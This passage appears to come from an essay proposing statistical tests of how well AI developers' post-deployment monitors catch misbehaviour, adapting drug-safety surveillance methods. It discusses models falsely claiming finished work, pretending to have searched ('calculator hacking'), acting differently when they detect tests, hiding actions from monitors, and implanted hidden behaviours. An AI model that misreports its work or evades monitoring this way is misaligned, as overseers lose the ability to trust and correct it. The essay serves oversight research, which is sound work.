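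Several proposals borrow from medicine. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues for a government system of adverse event reporting, like the one for drugs. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) adapts drug-safety monitoring to AI products, with separate baselines for different groups of users and with evaluators who are financially independent of the companies. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals should run formal statistical tests for changes in a program's input data and for loss of accuracy. They cite a review that found surveillance plans for only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with FDA.

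The test proposed below combines these ideas with OMOP's approach. No developer is known to have carried it out in full.

### Finding a case and detecting a change

Case finding means deciding whether one session, such as a conversation or an agent's task, contains a particular behaviour. Measuring its accuracy is like checking a billing code for a heart attack against the patient's chart. Signal detection means deciding whether one model version shows the behaviour more often than another. Measuring its accuracy is like OMOP's test of whether a method could distinguish harmful drugs from harmless ones.

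Good case finding does not guarantee good signal detection. Suppose a model falsely claims to have finished its work in 10 of every 100,000 coding sessions and 1 of every 100,000 other sessions. A new version behaves identically, but programmers adopt it first, so coding makes up 40% of its sessions, compared with 10% for the old version. Even a monitor that labels every session correctly would find 4.6 cases per 100,000 sessions with the new version and 1.9 with the old one. The new version would seem 2.4 times as bad because a larger share of its sessions involved coding.

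A monitor that misses half of the cases in both versions can still give the right ratio of case rates between the versions if it raises few false alerts. A developer therefore needs to publish separate error rates for case finding and signal detection.

### Why most alerts about rare behaviour are false

Suppose a behaviour occurs in 1 of every 100,000 sessions, and a monitor flags 80% of the sessions that contain it and 0.1% of those that do not. In a million sessions, the monitor would on average flag 8 of the 10 that contain the behaviour and about 1,000 that do not.

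| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 1,000 | 1,008 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 998,990 | 998,992 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the alerts are correct, so reviewers have to read 126 alerts for each real case. OMOP's methods would have had the same problem in a wide search, but the behaviour being monitored here is much rarer. For half of the alerts to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 125,000.

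The false-positive rate is fairly easy to measure. Almost every session is harmless, so reviewers can read the alerts, count the false ones and divide by the number of sessions. By the rule of three, a monitor that raised no false alerts in 375,000 harmless sessions would probably have a rate below 1 in 125,000.

Social media companies have already faced this problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to posts breaking its rules. A language model labels a new sample of posts every day. If 0.1% of views go to such posts and the model wrongly labels 0.1% of the rest as violations, about half of its positive labels are wrong. The team therefore focuses on reducing false positives, while requiring the model to keep finding enough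 of the real violations.

Accuracy can also vary widely between behaviours. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) tested a classifier that sorts incidents involving language models into types of risk. The share of its labels that were correct ranged from 93% for one type to 13% for another. A single average would not show which types had mostly wrong labels.

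### Measuring what a monitor misses

Missed cases are harder to count because they are scattered among sessions that nobody has reason to read. In the example, one session in 500,000 is a missed case, so finding 20 would mean reading a random sample of about 10 million sessions. The same calculation for heart attacks gave a sample of 100,000 medical charts.

Reviewers can read fewer sessions if they sample the riskier ones more heavily. Pinterest gives each post a risk score, samples high-scoring posts more often and then weights the results to correct for the oversampling. In three policy areas, this raised the share of violations in the sample 6- to 11-fold. For an AI monitor, reviewers might read all of the 10,000 riskiest unflagged sessions and 1 in 100 of the others. Each missed case found in the 1-in-100 sample would then count as 100.

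The result is correct on average, but a single unexpected case can change it greatly. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports this problem with weighted estimates based on 1,024 labelled outputs. Some were far below the direct count of failures, and others were far above it because one rare failure dominated the estimate.

Evaluators can instead plant cases in the monitor's input. If the monitor finds 16 of 20, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%. Finding 160 of 200 would narrow the interval to 74% to 85%. The 200 cases have to differ in more than wording, since 20 reworded copies of each of ten scenarios would provide little more information than the ten originals.

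The evaluators should follow each planted case until someone who can act on it receives an alert. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined this in *Catching One in Five*, using test conversations from their own company's agent, which takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the automatic pass-or-fail check flagged none.

The language model that graded a set of 220 conversations noted a possible bug in 125 of them. Of these notes, 114 described problems with confirming an order or with the contents of the basket. The grading form had no suitable category, so the model filed 113 of them under "brand voice". The pass-or-fail check did not use the grades, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. Testing the grading model alone would not have revealed this fault.

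#### Correcting the count

Once evaluators have measured both error rates, they can estimate how common the behaviour really is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula, which can be written as:

true rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, this is (0.1008% − 0.1%) / (80% − 0.1%), or 0.001%, which is correct. But if the evaluators had measured the false-positive rate as 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the answer would be more than 13 times the true value. If they had measured it as 0.11%, the answer would be negative. For rare behaviours, it is safer to have people check every alert and divide the number of confirmed cases by the sensitivity, which in the example gives 8 / 0.8, or 10 cases.

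The correction works better for common behaviours. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) applied a similar correction to 2,977 UK police logs. A language model had found evidence of substance misuse in 12.8% of them, but the estimate fell to 5.0% (3.7% to 6.5%) after correcting for the errors that human reviewers found. *AuAu* (2026), an audit of authoritarian tendencies in language models, uses the formula and includes uncertainty about the error rates in its confidence intervals. Zhang and colleagues point out that no correction can recover the true rate when a monitor flags nothing.

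### Testing whether monitoring detects a worse model

OMOP tested methods on pairs of drugs and outcomes. Evaluators could test AI monitoring on pairs of changes and behaviours. A positive control would be a change known to have made a behaviour more common, and a negative control would be a change that could not have affected it.

Models trained to misbehave could supply positive controls. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 language models in which researchers implanted hidden behaviours. Evaluators could add sessions from such models to copies of ordinary records, so customers would never use the models. If a behaviour already occurs in 10 of a million sessions, adding 10 more creates a true ratio of 2. OHDSI made positive controls similarly, by adding simulated illnesses to real patient records.

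Past incidents could supply other test cases. Evaluators would run the monitor on the records that existed before anyone noticed the problem, and see when it raised an alert. OpenAI has already turned failures that its pre-release tests missed into new tests. But an incident is no longer a fair test once the developer has adjusted the monitor to catch it, so outside evaluators would need to keep some cases secret.

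Negative controls require more care, because retraining a model can change behaviours unintentionally, and evaluators cannot assume that a new version leaves any behaviour unaffected. They could instead compare sessions with the same unchanged model in different weeks or countries. The users and their requests would differ, so the monitoring could raise a false alarm. Randomly dividing one week's sessions into two groups would test only for chance errors, because the groups would not differ systematically. The last digit of a social security number is a useless control in a drug study for the same reason.

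Misbehaviour rates can differ substantially between periods even without a new model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked misbehaviour in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The rates often varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. Some of this variation may reflect updates to the model's instructions, so evaluators would have to exclude periods with such updates before using the remaining periods as negative controls.

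#### How many sessions a comparison needs

Suppose a new version doubles the rate in the earlier example from 10 to 20 cases per million sessions. The expected number of alerts rises only from 1,008 to 1,016, and chance would often produce a difference of 45. If reviewers remove the false alerts, the expected number of confirmed cases rises from 8 to 16, but two equally safe versions would still produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time.

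An 80% chance of detecting the doubling would require nearly 3 million sessions with each version, even if reviewers made no mistakes. A product with a million sessions a day would reach that number in three days. One with 10,000 a day would need more than nine months, by which time the developer might have replaced both versions.

AI developers have a large advantage over drug regulators because they can randomly assign sessions to the old or new version, which removes the kind of confounding that OMOP's methods struggled with. They can also give both versions the same requests and compare the answers. But they cannot do either when they release a new version to everyone at once and only later ask whether it behaves worse.

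Evaluators should publish the behaviours, controls, comparison groups and alert threshold before seeing the results. They should also repeat the test on several products, because OMOP found that a method's accuracy varied between databases. Similarly, a monitor that works well on chatbot conversations may do badly on an agent's long record of commands.

### How close has anyone come?

Williams and colleagues have come closest to running such a test. They took conversations from an earlier model, removed everything after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. Another language model counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They later repeated the counts on the newer model's replies to real users.

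For GPT-5.4, the forecast was within a factor of two of the later rate for 15 of the 20 behaviours. All five of the larger errors were underestimates. The largest was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

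The team registered its analysis in advance, so readers can see how later corrections affected the results. In the registered comparison, the forecasts beat estimates based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, with a p-value of 0.006. The team then found an error in how it had calculated the estimates from those prompts. Correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047, and the team says this result should not count as confirmation.

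This tested the forecasts rather than the monitor. The same grading model counted misbehaviour before and after release, so if it missed a behaviour both times, the forecast would look accurate.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar gap. The team concluded that GPT-5.4 had no new kind occurring in about 3 or more of every 100,000 replies. A behaviour that common would appear about 20 times in the sample of roughly 700,000. But this conclusion depends on the search detecting anything that appeared at least ten times, and the only evidence that it can is that it would have found calculator hacking in an earlier model. Evaluators could test this by planting 20 unfamiliar behaviours, ten times each, and counting how many the search detected.

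### What a developer could publish

A developer could fill in a table like this for each behaviour it monitors. The figures are invented, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Case finding | Signal detection |
|---|---|---|
| Positive controls | 200 planted sessions | 20 planted increases |
| Negative controls | 1 million ordinary sessions | 60 comparisons with no real change |
| Sensitivity | 80% (74% to 85%) | 80% (56% to 94%) |
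| False-positive rate | 0.1% (0.094% to 0.106%) | 5% (1% to 14%) |
| Median time to detection | 6 hours | 12 days |
| Coverage of 95% intervals | Not applicable | 85% (75% to 92%) |
| Sessions left out | Those the company does not store | Those the company does not store |

Time to detection should run from the first occurrence until an alert reaches someone who has the authority to stop the system. Missed cases have to stay in the calculation, recorded as taking longer than the test lasted. Otherwise, a monitor that found only the 5 easiest of 20 cases within an hour would look better than one that found 16 within a day.

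When the developer estimates how much more common a behaviour has become, it can also measure coverage, the share of its intervals that contain the true ratio. In the table, 68 of 80 intervals did, so they were too narrow overall. The developer could use the negative controls to widen later intervals, as drug researchers do with empirical calibration.

The row for excluded sessions matters because the measured error rates may not apply to them. The OpenAI forecasts, for example, covered ChatGPT conversations but excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files and conversations by business customers on the Enterprise plan.

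### Who could run the test?

Developers hold the sessions and often cannot share them. Rao and colleagues cite privacy promises to business customers and legal limits on disclosing personal data. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) warns that separate stores of data may also limit monitoring across organisations.

Sentinel's distributed queries offer one way around this. An outside body could write a program that tests the monitoring, and each developer could run it on its own computers and return only totals. The developers would first need a common format for recording the model version, the agent's actions, the monitor's alerts and how staff responded. They would also need to define each behaviour the same way, which is difficult because even public databases of AI incidents use different criteria.

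Medical AI has some early versions of this arrangement. FDA lists a research project on monitoring AI models through "federated evaluation", which generally means testing a model where the data are held. The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, proposes periodic retesting that keeps a device's code hidden from hospitals and patient data hidden from manufacturers. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags* describes a plan by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) to add a monitoring feature to its national registry of AI models, so health systems can share results on agreed measures.

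Sentinel's model is weaker for AI monitoring because an AI developer would be testing its own product and its own monitor, whereas an insurer has little reason to hide a drug's side effects. An independent body should therefore choose the planted cases and keep them secret until the test is over. It could submit some of them through ordinary customer accounts, with the agreement of senior managers but without warning the monitoring staff. It could then ask for the full list of alerts and check which of its cases were on it.

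Outsiders can learn a little without a developer's records. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. Researchers could use public conversations to estimate how often a model misbehaves, but would need the developer's alerts to find out how often its monitor misses the misbehaviour.

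### Where the comparison with drugs is weak

A drug's chemistry stays the same for decades, whereas developers may change an AI model within weeks. Drug researchers dealt with slower changes, such as new diagnosis codes and prescribing habits. The monitor is often a language model too, so its error rates can change whenever the developer updates it. Dobi and colleagues found large differences in sensitivity between labelling models, and they insist on retesting after every update. Developers should be able to do the same at little expense by rerunning a fixed set of planted cases, although new products would still require new cases.

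Users also learn how to phrase requests to a new model, so last year's sessions may not represent this year's. Drug surveillance had a similar problem, since doctors avoided giving naproxen to patients who had recently bled. Deliberate evasion is largely new, because someone who wants help with a crime can keep rewording a request until the monitor stops flagging it. Publishing error rates could show such people which behaviours a company monitors badly, so a developer might give the full table to a regulator and withhold some rows from the public.

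Unlike drugs, models may also behave differently when they detect a test. OpenAI reports that such awareness has already affected the results of tests for unwanted behaviour. When Williams and colleagues used a GPT-5.2 model to identify tests from complete transcripts, it labelled about 99% or more of the traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated conversations they had created. Realistic planted cases are therefore possible, at least for chatbots.

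Evaluators can partly avoid the problem by giving the monitor finished transcripts, because the model that produced them can no longer change its behaviour. But this does not show whether an agent would hide its actions if it suspected a monitor was watching. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning could also become less accurate if that reasoning reveals less of the model's intentions in future models.

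Planted cases may be easier to find than real ones. OMOP's critics made a similar complaint about using well-known side effects as test cases, and simulated harms in patient records lacked some of the confounding that affects real ones. In *AuditBench*, auditors found hidden behaviours more easily in models trained on artificial documents than in models trained on examples of the behaviour, and training models not to confess made the task harder still. Evaluators should therefore include several kinds of planted case and report sensitivity for each. They should also have people read a sample of unflagged sessions, since real missed cases there would show that the planted ones were too easy.

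Copies of the same model can fail together, whereas in most drug studies one patient's heart attack does not cause another's. Statistical tests such as MaxSPRT assume this independence. AI agents can share instructions or copy one another, as they did on the message board before the attack on Hugging Face. A thousand bad sessions may then be a single event, and a confidence interval calculated as if they were independent will be much too narrow.

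The most serious objection is that the worst outcomes may have no precedent. Drug regulators also face unexpected harms, but a new side effect usually produces an illness that doctors can recognise and record. A new kind of AI failure may fit none of the categories that a monitor checks, and a single case could do great damage. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A test of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing one. Sampling risky sessions more heavily could improve those odds, but evaluators could not know which sessions were risky if the failure depended on abilities no earlier model had.
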